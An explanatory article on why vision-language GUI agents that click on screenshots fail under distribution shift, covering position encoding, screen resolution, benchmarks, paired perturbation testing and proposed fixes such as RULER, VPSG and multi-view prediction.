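# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution failure in vision-language models that act on screenshots

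## How a vision-language model turns a screenshot into a click

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can encode an action, such as a click at a given point, which a small program can then carry out. A system that works this way is called a graphical user interface (GUI) agent. It repeatedly observes the screen and acts on it, operating software through the same windows, buttons and menus that people use.

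Developers train these models on a finite set of screens, and users then run them on others, such as a monitor with a different resolution, a redesigned website, or a desktop where a notification covers half the form. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift, and GUI agents often do worse under it. The possible causes lie at different steps in the model's processing, and following one instruction, "click Submit", from the screenshot to the click helps to locate them.

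### The loop of observing and acting

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of computer tasks, describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the computer is in state s_t, which includes files and settings not visible in a screenshot. The agent receives an observation o_t, typically a screenshot, and outputs an action a_t. The action changes the state to s_(t+1), and the agent receives a new observation. In OSWorld an action is Python code such as click(300, 540), which a software library turns into a mouse click inside a virtual machine. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

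The network keeps no memory between steps, so the surrounding software rebuilds the whole input each time. *UI-TARS* (2025) presents a GUI agent of the same name, whose input consists of the instruction, all earlier actions and the short reasoning texts before them, and the screenshots from only the last five steps, because screenshots take up far more of the input than text does. *SCA* (2026), on training GUI agents, uses a simpler prompt with one screenshot, the command, the action history and a list of permitted actions. The model must answer with an action, a point and any text to type. For "click Submit", a correct answer might be the action "click" with the point [1344, 700].

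### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that it represents as vectors of numbers, so the screenshot must be converted into vectors of the same kind. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works in a family of open models from Alibaba that several GUI agents are built on. The software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of features for each. A small network, the merger, combines every block of four neighbouring patches into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels produces 1,024 tokens; the newer Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces 784.

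For a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the nearest multiples of 28 are 1932 and 1092, which gives 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens. A Submit button 90 pixels wide and 32 high overlaps between 8 and 15 patches, depending on where it falls. Many targets are smaller. *UI-TARS* gives the example of a 10 by 10 pixel icon, smaller than one patch, on a screen of this size.

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces UGround, a model that divides a large screenshot into at most 36 slices of 224 by 224 pixels and encodes each slice separately. This limits the input to 1344 by 1344 pixels, or 896 by 2016 for a tall screen.

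The features describe what a patch looks like, and a position code gives its place on the screen. Qwen's models use rotary position embedding, which treats a vector inside the language model as a series of pairs of numbers and rotates pair j by the angle m × θ_j. Here m is the position and θ_j = b^(−2j/d), where b is a constant and d is the length of the vector. The first pairs rotate quickly as m increases, which helps distinguish neighbouring positions, while the last pairs rotate slowly, which helps represent long distances. Text needs only one position number, but an image token has a height index, a width index and a time index that stays constant within a still picture. Separate parts of the vector encode these three indices.

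Designers have not settled how to divide the fast and slow pairs among these axes. Qwen2.5-VL assigns them in consecutive blocks, so height and width occupy different frequency bands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, argue that this makes the model represent position unevenly across the two axes. Qwen3-VL interleaves the pairs so that every axis gets the full range of frequencies, though the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives long video as the reason.

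### From tokens to coordinates

The language model receives the image tokens, the instruction and the history as one sequence. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, which lets the model connect the word "Submit" in the instruction with the patches that show it. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. In most GUI agents the coordinates are part of that text, so the model outputs the digits 1, 3, 4, 4 the same way it outputs words.

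Wang and colleagues call this mapping implicit. Only a patch's position code carries information about where it lies, and the model has to learn from training alone how to turn that code into the right digits. In the example, the centre of the button at (1344, 700) moves to about (1352, 708) after resizing, which lies in column 48 and row 25 of the token grid, counting from zero. The model has to convert those two indices, along with whatever the features encode about the button's place inside the token, into two coordinates. Errors in that conversion are one reason a change of resolution can shift the click. *GUI-Actor* (2025) avoids generating digits by having its model select the patches that show the target.

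Models also use different coordinate systems. Qwen2.5-VL outputs pixel positions in the input image, and its developers argue that real sizes teach the model about scale. Qwen3-VL, released by the same team nine months later, outputs numbers from 0 to 1000 along each axis, whatever the image size. The team argues that this makes the model more robust to changes in resolution and aspect ratio. In this system the Submit button is at (700, 648), and the software must divide these numbers by 1000 and multiply them by the screen's width and height to get pixels. If the software used the numbers as pixels, the click would land more than 600 pixels too far to the left, even though the model had found the button. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for phone agents, therefore specifies the coordinate system in each prompt: a frame of 705 by 1567 for Claude, the screenshot's own pixels for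 GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, and 1000 by 1000 for the other models.

### Planning, grounding and checking

An instruction such as "send this expense form to my manager" requires more work than "Click Submit", which practically names its target. The agent must choose the next step (planning) and then find the place on the screenshot that the step refers to (grounding). After the click, it must check whether the form was sent.

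Some systems split the work between models. In SeeAct-V, the framework of Gou and colleagues, a general model such as GPT-4o receives the screenshot and writes a plan that includes a description of the element to act on. UGround, a grounding model, takes that description and the same screenshot and returns coordinates. A grounding model has to handle descriptions of the same button by its looks ("the blue button labelled Submit"), its position ("the button under the email field") or its function ("send the form").

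*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such modular agents with native ones, in which a single model learns planning and grounding together. Modular agents can use the best available planner, but their parts may work poorly together; joint training aligns planning and grounding more naturally. The modular design makes errors easier to trace, because researchers can read the description that the planner passes to the grounding model. The planner failed if the description names the wrong button, and the grounding model failed if the description names the right button but the click misses it.

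The model uses the next screenshot to check whether its action worked. The training data for UI-TARS includes pairs of successive screenshots, and the model has to describe what changed between them and determine whether a click or keystroke took place. Some pairs show changes that no action caused, such as an animation or a background refresh. The distinction matters because the screen can change even when a click has failed, or still show a loading spinner after one that worked.

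### Screenshots alone, or with structured text

Many agents receive a structured observation along with the screenshot. This is a text description of the interface, either the HTML or element tree of a web page or the accessibility tree that operating systems maintain for screen readers. It lists elements with their types and labels, and often their positions. OSWorld supplies both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and *Agent S* (2024) uses both, adding text recognised in the image to the tree. Such an agent can look up a button named "Submit" in the tree and may never need to estimate its position from pixels.

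Gou and colleagues argue for giving the model only a screenshot. HTML contains much that is irrelevant to the task and, by one measurement they cite, can take up to ten times as many tokens as the corresponding image. Accessibility trees are shorter, but they depend on developers to fill in the labels, and a 2024 survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM found errors on 95.9% of the top million home pages, with an average of 56.8 per page. Many desktop and older programs have no usable tree. They argue that a screenshot contains everything relevant to the user by design. This is true of what the screen currently displays, but a screenshot omits whatever lies below the visible part of the page, which a tree may include.

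The choice of input also affects which interface changes reach the model. A new colour scheme alters nearly every pixel of the screenshot but may not affect the tree. If a developer renames elements in the code, only the tree changes.

### How the models learn to click

Training starts with general data. Qwen2.5-VL trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens in three phases: 1.5 trillion of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition to train the vision encoder, then 2 trillion of mixed material to train the whole network, then 0.6 trillion with longer sequences. The mixture already includes screenshots from phones, websites and desktops with automatically generated element locations, as well as recordings of multi-step tasks.

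Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce recorded correct outputs. For grounding, each training example pairs a screenshot and a description of an element with the element's centre point. Gou and colleagues collected 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, most of them from web pages, because a browser can provide the exact box of every element it draws. They expected the skill to transfer to desktop and phone interfaces because designs are similar across platforms. UI-TARS trained an earlier Qwen model on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, then on a high-quality selection. In the last phase, annotators corrected the agent's wrong actions, and direct preference optimization made each correction more probable relative to the mistake.

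A click five pixels from the centre of the Submit button works just as well as one on the centre, but ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a recorded point and so counts the digits of its coordinates as wrong. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn reward, can score the click itself. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the point (x, y) lies inside the target's box and 0 if it does not, regardless of how the model arrived at the point. GTA1, one of the models compared in *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), began as a version of UI-TARS and received further training with a click reward. The method samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. According to *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), grounding suits reinforcement learning well because a program can verify the reward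 easily and accurately. *OmegaUse* (2026) lists a series of similar efforts and gives their aims as better generalisation and less dependence on dense annotation.

### What the common tests measure

ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro test grounding. Each question pairs a screenshot with a short instruction, such as "switch to weekly view in the calendar", and the answer is correct if the predicted point falls inside the target's box. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes the original ScreenSpot as having 1,272 instructions on more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktops. Version 2 corrects its annotation errors. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) focuses on professional software, including programming tools, computer-aided design and scientific analysis, with some office programs and operating-system tasks. It has close to 1,600 tasks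 (papers give slightly different counts) from 23 applications. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots reach 5120 by 2880 pixels, whereas most in ScreenSpot-v2 stay below 2560 by 1440.

OSWorld scores whole tasks, regardless of the route the agent takes. Its 369 tasks run on a real Ubuntu system with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. A script prepares the starting state, the agent works until it stops or runs out of steps, and another script checks the result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the second script retrieves the browser's cookie data and looks for them. People completed over 72% of the tasks in the original study. The best agent reached 12% in 2024, and model scores have since risen far above that.

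You can't calculate an agent's task success rate from its click accuracy alone, or the reverse. If a task takes ten clicks and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct about 60% of the time. The agent's actual success rate can be higher if it notices its mistakes, or lower if it plans badly, even with perfect grounding.

### Function or position

One model might learn to find the control that submits a form, while another learns that the coloured rectangle at the lower right is usually the correct target. On a screenshot where Submit is that rectangle, both output the same point and score 1, so the score can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a second screenshot of the same form with the positions of Submit and Cancel swapped.

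*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang et al.) raises this objection to ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld, because all three keep the scene fixed for each task. The objection also applies to how instructions are worded. If every instruction names its target, the test cannot show whether a model could also find one described by its position, such as "the button above Email".

These benchmarks contain hundreds of different screens, so a model that always clicked the lower right would fail on most of them, but one that had learned only where things usually are could still earn a good part of the score. Interface design follows conventions, with search boxes near the top and close buttons in a corner, and the conventions hold in the test screenshots much as they do in the training data. OSWorld agents see many screens during a task, but every attempt at the task starts from the same prepared state, and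 the final score mixes planning, grounding and checking. To find out what a model has learned about the Submit button, an experimenter needs to compare its clicks on pairs of screens that differ in one known respect.

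## What counts as distribution shift on a screen

Whether a screen is unusual for a model depends on what the model saw in training. Each training example for a GUI agent pairs an input x, which is a screenshot and an instruction (often with some history), with a correct action y. The training distribution P_train(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. It is the product of P_train(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P_train(y | x), which describes which action is correct for a given input.

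A second distribution, P_use(x, y), describes what the agent meets after release. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as any difference between the two distributions. They proposed a common term because earlier authors had called the same idea concept drift, changing environments or fracture points. They also discuss two common causes, both of which apply to screens. First, developers can collect some examples more easily than others, which is why web pages dominate UGround's training data. Second, the world changes after collection ends, as software does with every update.

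### Changed screens and changed rules

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons, which look different but are labeled by the same rule.

A website that moves its Submit button from the bottom of a form to the top produces a covariate shift. The screenshot changes, but the rule for acting on it is still to click the button marked Submit. The correct coordinates change only because the button has moved, though this can look like a change in the rule.

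In concept shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y | x) changes. Suppose the Done button in a blogging program used to save a draft, but after an update it publishes the post. The screen looks the same, but clicking Done is no longer correct for the instruction "save this without publishing".

Concept shift is the harder problem. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and any remedy must include further learning, possibly from new labelled examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise calls adaptation impossible without labelled data from the new setting. An agent can sometimes gather such data itself by pressing a button and looking at the next screenshot, but if the button publishes a post, the post is already public by then.

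The boundary between the two depends on what the input includes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) point out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change because of unrecorded factors. For a GUI agent, the software version is often such a factor. If the updated program displayed a tooltip reading "Publish now" over the Done button, the input would differ as well, and a model could in principle work out the right action from the screenshot.

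Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases where both factors change, but set them aside because they considered them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases may not be rarer in software, since a redesign often changes both how a program looks and what some of its controls do.

### Six kinds of change

Most differences between an agent's training and what users give it are in the screens. They fall into six kinds, according to what has changed.

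| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The size of the screen or of the elements on it | A browser at 70% zoom |
| Arrangement | The position or order of elements | Submit and Cancel in swapped places |
| Appearance | Colours, fonts, borders and icon styles | A dark theme |
| Content | The text, pictures and data on display | Another user's inbox, with longer subject lines |
| Unexpected state | A condition outside the normal course of the task | A cookie banner over the form |
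| Unfamiliar software | The program or website as a whole | An accounting package released last month |

Layout shift consists of changes in scale and arrangement, in which elements move or change size but the task stays the same. Different kinds of shift often occur together. For instance, a narrow window makes many websites fold their menu into a single icon, which changes the arrangement as well as the scale. Researchers also combine shifts on purpose. *GUI-Perturbed*, in which Wang and colleagues compare three related grounding models, includes an altered version that applies a new visual style and also shuffles the order of the buttons, so the results on that version can't show which change mattered.

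Other classifications start from the effect on the agent. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 42 everyday interface disturbances, sorts them by whether they affect what the agent sees (visual), when information becomes available (temporal), how the interface responds to actions (behavioural) or what its content appears to mean (logical). The benchmark counts both cookie banners and small fonts as visual because they interfere with perception, although an agent can close a banner but has to read a small font as it is.

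### Failures that have other causes

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable under the training distribution, and an OOD failure is a failure caused by that improbability. Agents also fail for several other reasons, and the cause may not be clear from a log of clicks.

A model's mistake on an unfamiliar screen is not in itself evidence of distribution shift, because models also make mistakes on ordinary screens. The models in *GUI-Perturbed* missed between 7% and 13% of the targets on unaltered web pages, even when the instruction named the target outright. A model that misses one button in ten on familiar pages will also miss some on unfamiliar ones, even if the change of page has no effect.

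Some instructions have no correct click. If a form lacks a Submit button, "click Submit" is impossible however familiar the form is, and the agent should report the problem or ask. The detector in *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats requests for non-existent functions as OOD, along with other screenshot-instruction pairs far from the agent's training data. It is useful to distinguish impossible requests from unfamiliar inputs, because training on more forms of this type might improve the agent's clicks but would not make the request possible.

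An agent may also pass a task and then fail it on the same screen by chance, because the model samples its output and the timing of the interface varies. *ComponentBench* (2026) measured this by running four models twice on the same 278 tasks, with identical code and the same model endpoints. Overall pass rates differed by at most 1.4% between runs, but individual tasks were much less stable. GPT-5 mini, working from pixels alone, passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

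In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied repeated runs on OSWorld and traced unreliability to randomness during execution, ambiguous task descriptions and variation in the agent's own behaviour. Ambiguity is easy to mistake for distribution shift. If "send the form" could refer to either of two buttons, the agent may choose one today and the other tomorrow even though the screen hasn't changed.

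Unlike ordinary variation, such as a designer moving a button, a deliberate attack is meant to make the agent fail or do harm. For example, an attacker may plant text on a page to redirect the agent (prompt injection). The changed screens can still look alike. *RealGUINoise* uses common, non-adversarial disturbances, but they include a fake search bar and a transparent frame that intercepts clicks, as some advertising overlays do. Such designs deceive human visitors and are not tuned to a particular model's weaknesses.

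### From a failure to its cause

Suppose an agent clicks correctly on one screen and wrongly on a changed version of it. The natural conclusion is that distribution shift caused the failure, meaning that the model was unfamiliar with the new screen. This follows only if three premises are true:

1. The new screen was rare in training.
2. The task stayed equally hard.
3. Nothing else changed, including the luck of the run.

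Cai and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much of a drop comes from which source. Let R_train(x) be the model's expected error on input x when correct answers follow the training rule, and R_use(x) its expected error under the rule that holds after release. Let S be a distribution of inputs that are common in both settings. The increase in average error is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of meeting more of the hard inputs that training also contained;
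- E_S[R_use − R_train], the effect of a changed rule on familiar inputs;
- E_use[R_use] − E_S[R_use], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

E is the average over the distribution in its subscript. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the terms always add up to the total increase.

Their example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict. Similar people might also have different chances of having a job there, or Maryland might have kinds of people who rarely appeared in the training data. Developers could respond by reweighting existing examples, labelling new data or looking for better input variables, or surveying the underrepresented groups.

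Only the last term measures unfamiliarity. The first is also a covariate shift, because the mix of inputs has changed. A drop in performance can therefore count as distribution shift in the formal sense without being caused by unfamiliar screens. Three cases show how the premises can fail.

**A zoomed-out page.** At 70% zoom, a Submit button of 90 by 32 pixels shrinks to about 63 by 22 and covers 3 to 8 of Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens instead of 8 to 15. A click 13 pixels above the centre hits the original button but misses the smaller one. A model that clicks as precisely as before would therefore score worse, which makes the second premise false. The third is doubtful too, because zooming out usually brings more of the page, and so more buttons, into view. A fairer test would compare the shrunken buttons with buttons that are 63 by 22 pixels at normal zoom. If the model misses both equally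 often, the size of the target is enough to explain the drop.

**A new application that follows old conventions.** An agent fails in an accounting program released after its training ended. No training screenshot shows this program, but that alone does not establish the first premise, that the input is rare. Nearly every full screenshot is unique at the level of pixels, even in familiar programs, so rarity is useful only relative to some description of the screen. Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting features of the input replace the input itself. Described by its layout, the new program may be quite ordinary, with a search box at the top, a table in the middle and Save at the lower right. The agent may have failed because it did not know a bookkeeping rule, in which case it might have failed in an old accounting program too. No one can check whether the difficulty stayed equal without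 an old version of the same screen.

In a mail program, a star marks a message as important and a flag sets a reminder. An update swaps the two functions but leaves the icons where they were. An agent asked to set a reminder still clicks the flag and fails. The screen is as common in the training data as it was before the update, so the input is not OOD. The correct action has changed, which makes this a concept shift. A detector that examines only the input cannot detect the change, and training on more varied layouts would not help. A grounding test that names its targets would also miss the update, because the correct response to "click the flag" is still the same. If Submit and Cancel swapped places, their labels would move with them, so the screenshot would still show which is which.

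### Comparing pairs of screens

The first premise is usually the hardest to check. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count how many screenshots showed a dark theme or a 70% zoom. Downloadable models can have the same problem. Anyone can download UI-TARS-1.5, but Wang and colleagues note that its training recipe is not public.

Researchers therefore tend to ask the narrower question of whether a particular change makes the model fail more often. They test this with paired perturbations, in which they change a screen in a controlled way, give the model the same instruction on both versions, and compare the results. Live websites also vary, but several things may change at once, so Wang and colleagues argue that a failure there can't be traced to a specific visual change.

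Their pairs come from saved web pages in Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. A program opens each page in a browser and renders it unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with the new style and button order. It then locates the target again in each version, because the correct box may have moved. Reviewers kept a case only if all four versions had a correct, centred box and the instruction fitted a single element, which left 390 cases. They accepted some odd-looking pages, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no real website would produce some of the versions. A drop in performance on those pages may exaggerate what users would see.

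*RealGUINoise* applies the same idea to whole tasks. Wu and colleagues inject a disturbance into a saved website or rebuild an Android app to include it, and keep the user's instruction, the intended outcome and the success criterion the same. Before the main experiment, people completed every task in a sample of the disturbed tasks within the agents' ten-step limit, so the tasks were still possible, although they may have been harder.

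Pairing mainly supports the third premise, and checks like these partly support the second. The first remains unresolved, because a well-made pair can show that a dark theme causes failures without showing that the model saw too few dark themes in training.

### Measuring the difference

For n pairs of screens, let b be the number that go from right to wrong under the change and c the number that go from wrong to right. The usual measures are:

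- Net drop = (b − c) / n, in percentage points. This equals accuracy on the original screens minus accuracy on the changed ones.
- Flip rate = (b + c) / n, the share of pairs whose outcome changes in either direction.
- Relative degradation = (p_original − p_changed) / p_original, where p is the success rate. This expresses the drop as a share of what the model could do before.

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 pairs, the model's answer goes from right to wrong in 12 and from wrong to right in 10. The flip rate is 22%, but the net drop in accuracy is only 2 points. If the model got 80 of the original screens right, it now gets 78, a relative degradation of 2.5%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore underestimate how many outcomes differed between the original and changed screens.

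McNemar's test checks whether a net drop is larger than chance would produce. It ignores pairs whose outcome stayed the same and compares b with c. If the change had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With many flips, researchers calculate (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above about 3.84 gives p < 0.05. With fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues use exact coin-toss probabilities instead.

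The invented experiment has 22 flips, split 12 to 10. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 83% of the time, so the experiment provides no evidence of a real drop. It doesn't rule one out either, because with only 100 pairs, the 95% range for the true effect runs from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 11. If the split had been 20 to 2, the flip rate would still be 22%, but the net drop would be 18 points and p would be about 0.0001. Restyling in *GUI-Perturbed* gave a result closer to the 12 to 10 split, with 378 of 4,680 predictions getting worse and 320 getting better.

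McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Those 4,680 predictions come from the same 390 screens, each used with three models, two types of instruction and two prompting modes, so they carry less information than predictions on 4,680 separate screens would.

A flip rate also needs a baseline. If running the model twice on the unchanged screens flipped 17 outcomes in 100, much as *ComponentBench* found for GPT-5 mini on its own tasks, then most of the 22 flips in the example could be random variation. Repeating the original condition shows how far the flip rate under the perturbation exceeds the rate without it.

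Relative degradation and net drop can rank agents quite differently. In *RealGUINoise*, one agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and another from 31.3% to 17.9%. The net drops were similar, at 14.2 and 13.4 points, but the relative degradation was 16.6% for the stronger agent and 42.9% for the weaker one.

These scores count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, which reduces the effect of bad luck but can also make a drop in reliability look smaller. If an agent's chance of success on each independent attempt falls from 60% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in three falls only from about 94% to 88%. A user who gives the agent one attempt per task would still face the full ten-point drop.

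## Why screen size and resolution change where the model clicks

An agent that handles a program well on a laptop can fail at it on a 4K monitor, even if every button looks the same to the user. The software may shrink the larger screenshot before the model receives it. If it doesn't, the image has more tokens, some of them at positions that never occurred in training. The target also tends to fill a smaller share of the image. Each of these changes can shift the click, and they need different fixes.

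### What shrinking a screenshot costs

Gou and colleagues limited UGround's landscape images to a width of 1344 pixels to balance the range of screens the model supports against its speed. Shrinking a screenshot 3840 pixels wide to fit this limit multiplies every length by 1344 / 3840 = 0.35. An icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8.4 pixels, narrower than one 14-pixel patch in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder.

Converting the click back to full-screen coordinates then enlarges any error. Suppose the model's click lands 5 pixels to the side of the icon's centre in the small image. The software divides by 0.35, so the real click lands about 14 pixels from the centre. The icon extends only 12 pixels to either side, so the click misses. On a screen that was 1344 pixels wide to begin with, a click with the same 5-pixel error would have hit.

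Shrinking also causes misses that have nothing to do with the model's ability. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a study of spatial errors in grounding, found that three commercial services shrink large screenshots on their own servers and return clicks in the coordinates of the smaller image. The caller gets no notice and has to scale the coordinates back up. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet and about 1,500 from GPT-5 needed this correction. *Bel* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a shared test script. The script shrinks the 81 largest ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots but compares the resulting clicks with boxes measured at full size. These coordinate mismatches make some published scores on large screens too low.

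### From a position code to a pixel number

Suppose the model receives the 3840-pixel image at full size. At 28 pixels per token, the image has 137 columns of tokens. A target in column c lies between pixels 28c and 28c + 27, but c reaches the model only through the rotary encoding, which rotates each pair of numbers by c times that pair's speed, θ_j. When an attention layer compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens.

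With b = 10,000 and d = 128 in the formula θ_j = b^(−2j/d), the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian, or 57°, per column. That separates neighbouring columns well, but the angle repeats after about six columns. The pair with j = 32 rotates by only 0.01 radians per column, so its angle doesn't repeat on any ordinary screen, but neighbouring columns differ by just 0.6°. The model needs fast pairs to tell column 48 from column 49 and slow pairs to tell column 48 from column 54.

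Training on images up to 2000 pixels wide covers only columns 0 to 70, where the slow pair rotates by at most 40°. On the 3840-pixel screen it reaches 78°, and no training example connected angles beyond 40° with any digits. If the model writes coordinates in pixels, there were also no correct answers in training with a horizontal coordinate above 2000. The network may still extrapolate correctly, but training did not require it to.

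Wang and colleagues, who proposed this account of implicit mapping in October 2025, attribute Qwen2.5-VL's uneven encoding of height and width to the order of its blocks of rotation pairs. The time index uses the fastest-rotating pairs, height the middle ones and width the slowest. A screenshot has only one time index, so by their account the fastest rotations carry no information about position on the screen.

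### Markers that state the coordinates

If the model has trouble turning angles into digits, labeling positions in the image with written coordinates should help. Wang and colleagues do this by adding RULER tokens before the image. Each token's text is a pixel coordinate, and the token shares the position code of the patches at that coordinate.

After resizing, the centre of the Submit button from the earlier example lay at (1352, 708), in column 48 and row 25. RULER provides a marker at every eighth index. The marker for index 48 is 1344, so the model can copy that number and add 8 to get the horizontal coordinate. Tokens are square, so the same markers work for the vertical coordinate, where the model can copy 672 from index 24 and add 36. The amount to add is always below 8 × 28 = 224, whatever the screen size.

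Wang and colleagues trained several models on UGround's web data, about 8 million elements on 775,000 screenshots. Some of the models shared the LLaVA-NeXT design and differed only in position encoding and markers. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without markers.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, one position index per token | 83.1 | 26.8 |
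| With separate row and column indices | 84.0 | 29.2 |
| With interleaved speeds (I-MRoPE) | 84.5 | 29.4 |
| With interleaved speeds and RULER | 85.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with RULER | 89.0 | 37.2 |

The markers helped most on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screens are larger than those in the training data, as the theory predicts. The gain was 2.6 points, or about 41 more correct answers out of 1,581. (The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, from 31.1% to 37.2%, but the 31.1% is a different model's score.) Even with markers, the fine-tuned model missed 63% of the targets. Many of those misses may have causes other than screen size, since these models were trained only on websites and ScreenSpot-Pro consists of professional desktop software. Placing the markers closer together brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that the models'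 main difficulty was not adding a larger offset.

Interleaving the speeds added 0.2 points, or about three answers. The LLaVA-NeXT models had no time axis, so the comparison doesn't test what Qwen2.5-VL loses by assigning its fastest pairs to time.

A simpler approach is to state the screen's size in the prompt. *GuirlVG* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL on the original ScreenSpot. Accuracy was 87.4% without the size, 88.0% when only the test prompts included it, and 83.7% when both the training and test prompts included it.

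### A default place to click

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, tested what a model does without any position information. They shuffled the position codes of the image tokens, which removed information about where each patch belonged without changing its contents. They ran Qwen2.5-VL on the same screenshot several times with different shuffles.

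The clicks clustered in both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter versions, where two clicks were on average about 0.16 of the screen's diagonal apart. Tao and colleagues compare this with 0.52 for random points, but that appears to be the average for a square, measured in side lengths. On a widescreen display, random points average about 0.36 of the diagonal apart. The clicks were still less than half as far apart on average as random points, so the models do click some parts of the screen more than others.

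In one ScreenSpot-Pro case, the target was at (659, 857). The unaltered model clicked at (1024, 512), and with shuffled codes it clicked at (1024, 356). Tao and colleagues conclude that a large screen weakens the position information enough for the model to revert to its default. They also found similar clusters of errors on large screens without any shuffling. These clusters are less direct evidence, because shuffling destroys the position information while a large screen would at most degrade it.

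Their correction, Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance (VPSG), subtracts the default. The model runs once normally and three times with shuffled codes. For every digit v it could write next, the software computes

score(v) = log p_normal(v) − α × average of log p_shuffled(v).

A digit that is likely even without position information therefore loses some of its score. The weight α is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate and is multiplied by 0.4 for each digit after that, because a wrong first digit can move the click by a thousand pixels, while a wrong last digit can move it by only a few.

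On ScreenSpot-Pro, VPSG raised the smaller model's score from 11.6% to 13.3% and the larger one's from 18.5% to 19.1%, or about ten more correct answers for the larger model. With a constant α, the larger model scored 18.2%, below its uncorrected score. So the default exists, but either it causes only a small share of the errors or subtracting it does little to correct them.

### Predictions that flip when the view shifts

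If a model's grasp of position is fragile, shifting the screenshot slightly should also change where it clicks. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots with and without an added 28-pixel border. The predicted coordinates differed by 193 pixels on average, much more than the size of a typical target. About 15% of answers flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy barely changed because 7.3% of cases went from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right.

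In Qwen2.5-VL, each token is 28 pixels wide. A border of that width leaves most patches nearly unchanged but raises their indices by one, so the position codes are a plausible cause. However, the border also adds tokens to the input, and if the model sampled its answers, some would have changed anyway. The shifts were larger on high-resolution screens and for small targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both the difficulty of turning patches into coordinate digits and a shortage of large screens and small elements in the training data.

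At least one of the two answers was correct in 57.5% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a single answer. The proposed remedy, Multi-View Prediction (MVP), makes use of this. It crops regions of 1280 by 720 pixels around the image tokens that received the most attention while the model was writing its coordinates. It keeps the four crops that contain the most of those tokens (two for Qwen3-VL) and doubles their size. The model then answers separately for each crop and for the full screenshot. MVP groups answers that lie close together and clicks the centre of the largest group, since correct answers all fall inside one box and wrong ones tend to scatter.

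Zhang and colleagues also varied the procedure, again with GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Views and way of choosing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full screenshot only | 49.8 |
| Four bordered screenshots, largest group | 57.3 |
| Four crops at original size, largest group | 59.1 |
| Four enlarged crops, largest group | 61.7 |
| Four views, one answer at random | 55.7 |
| Four views, average of all answers | 46.6 |

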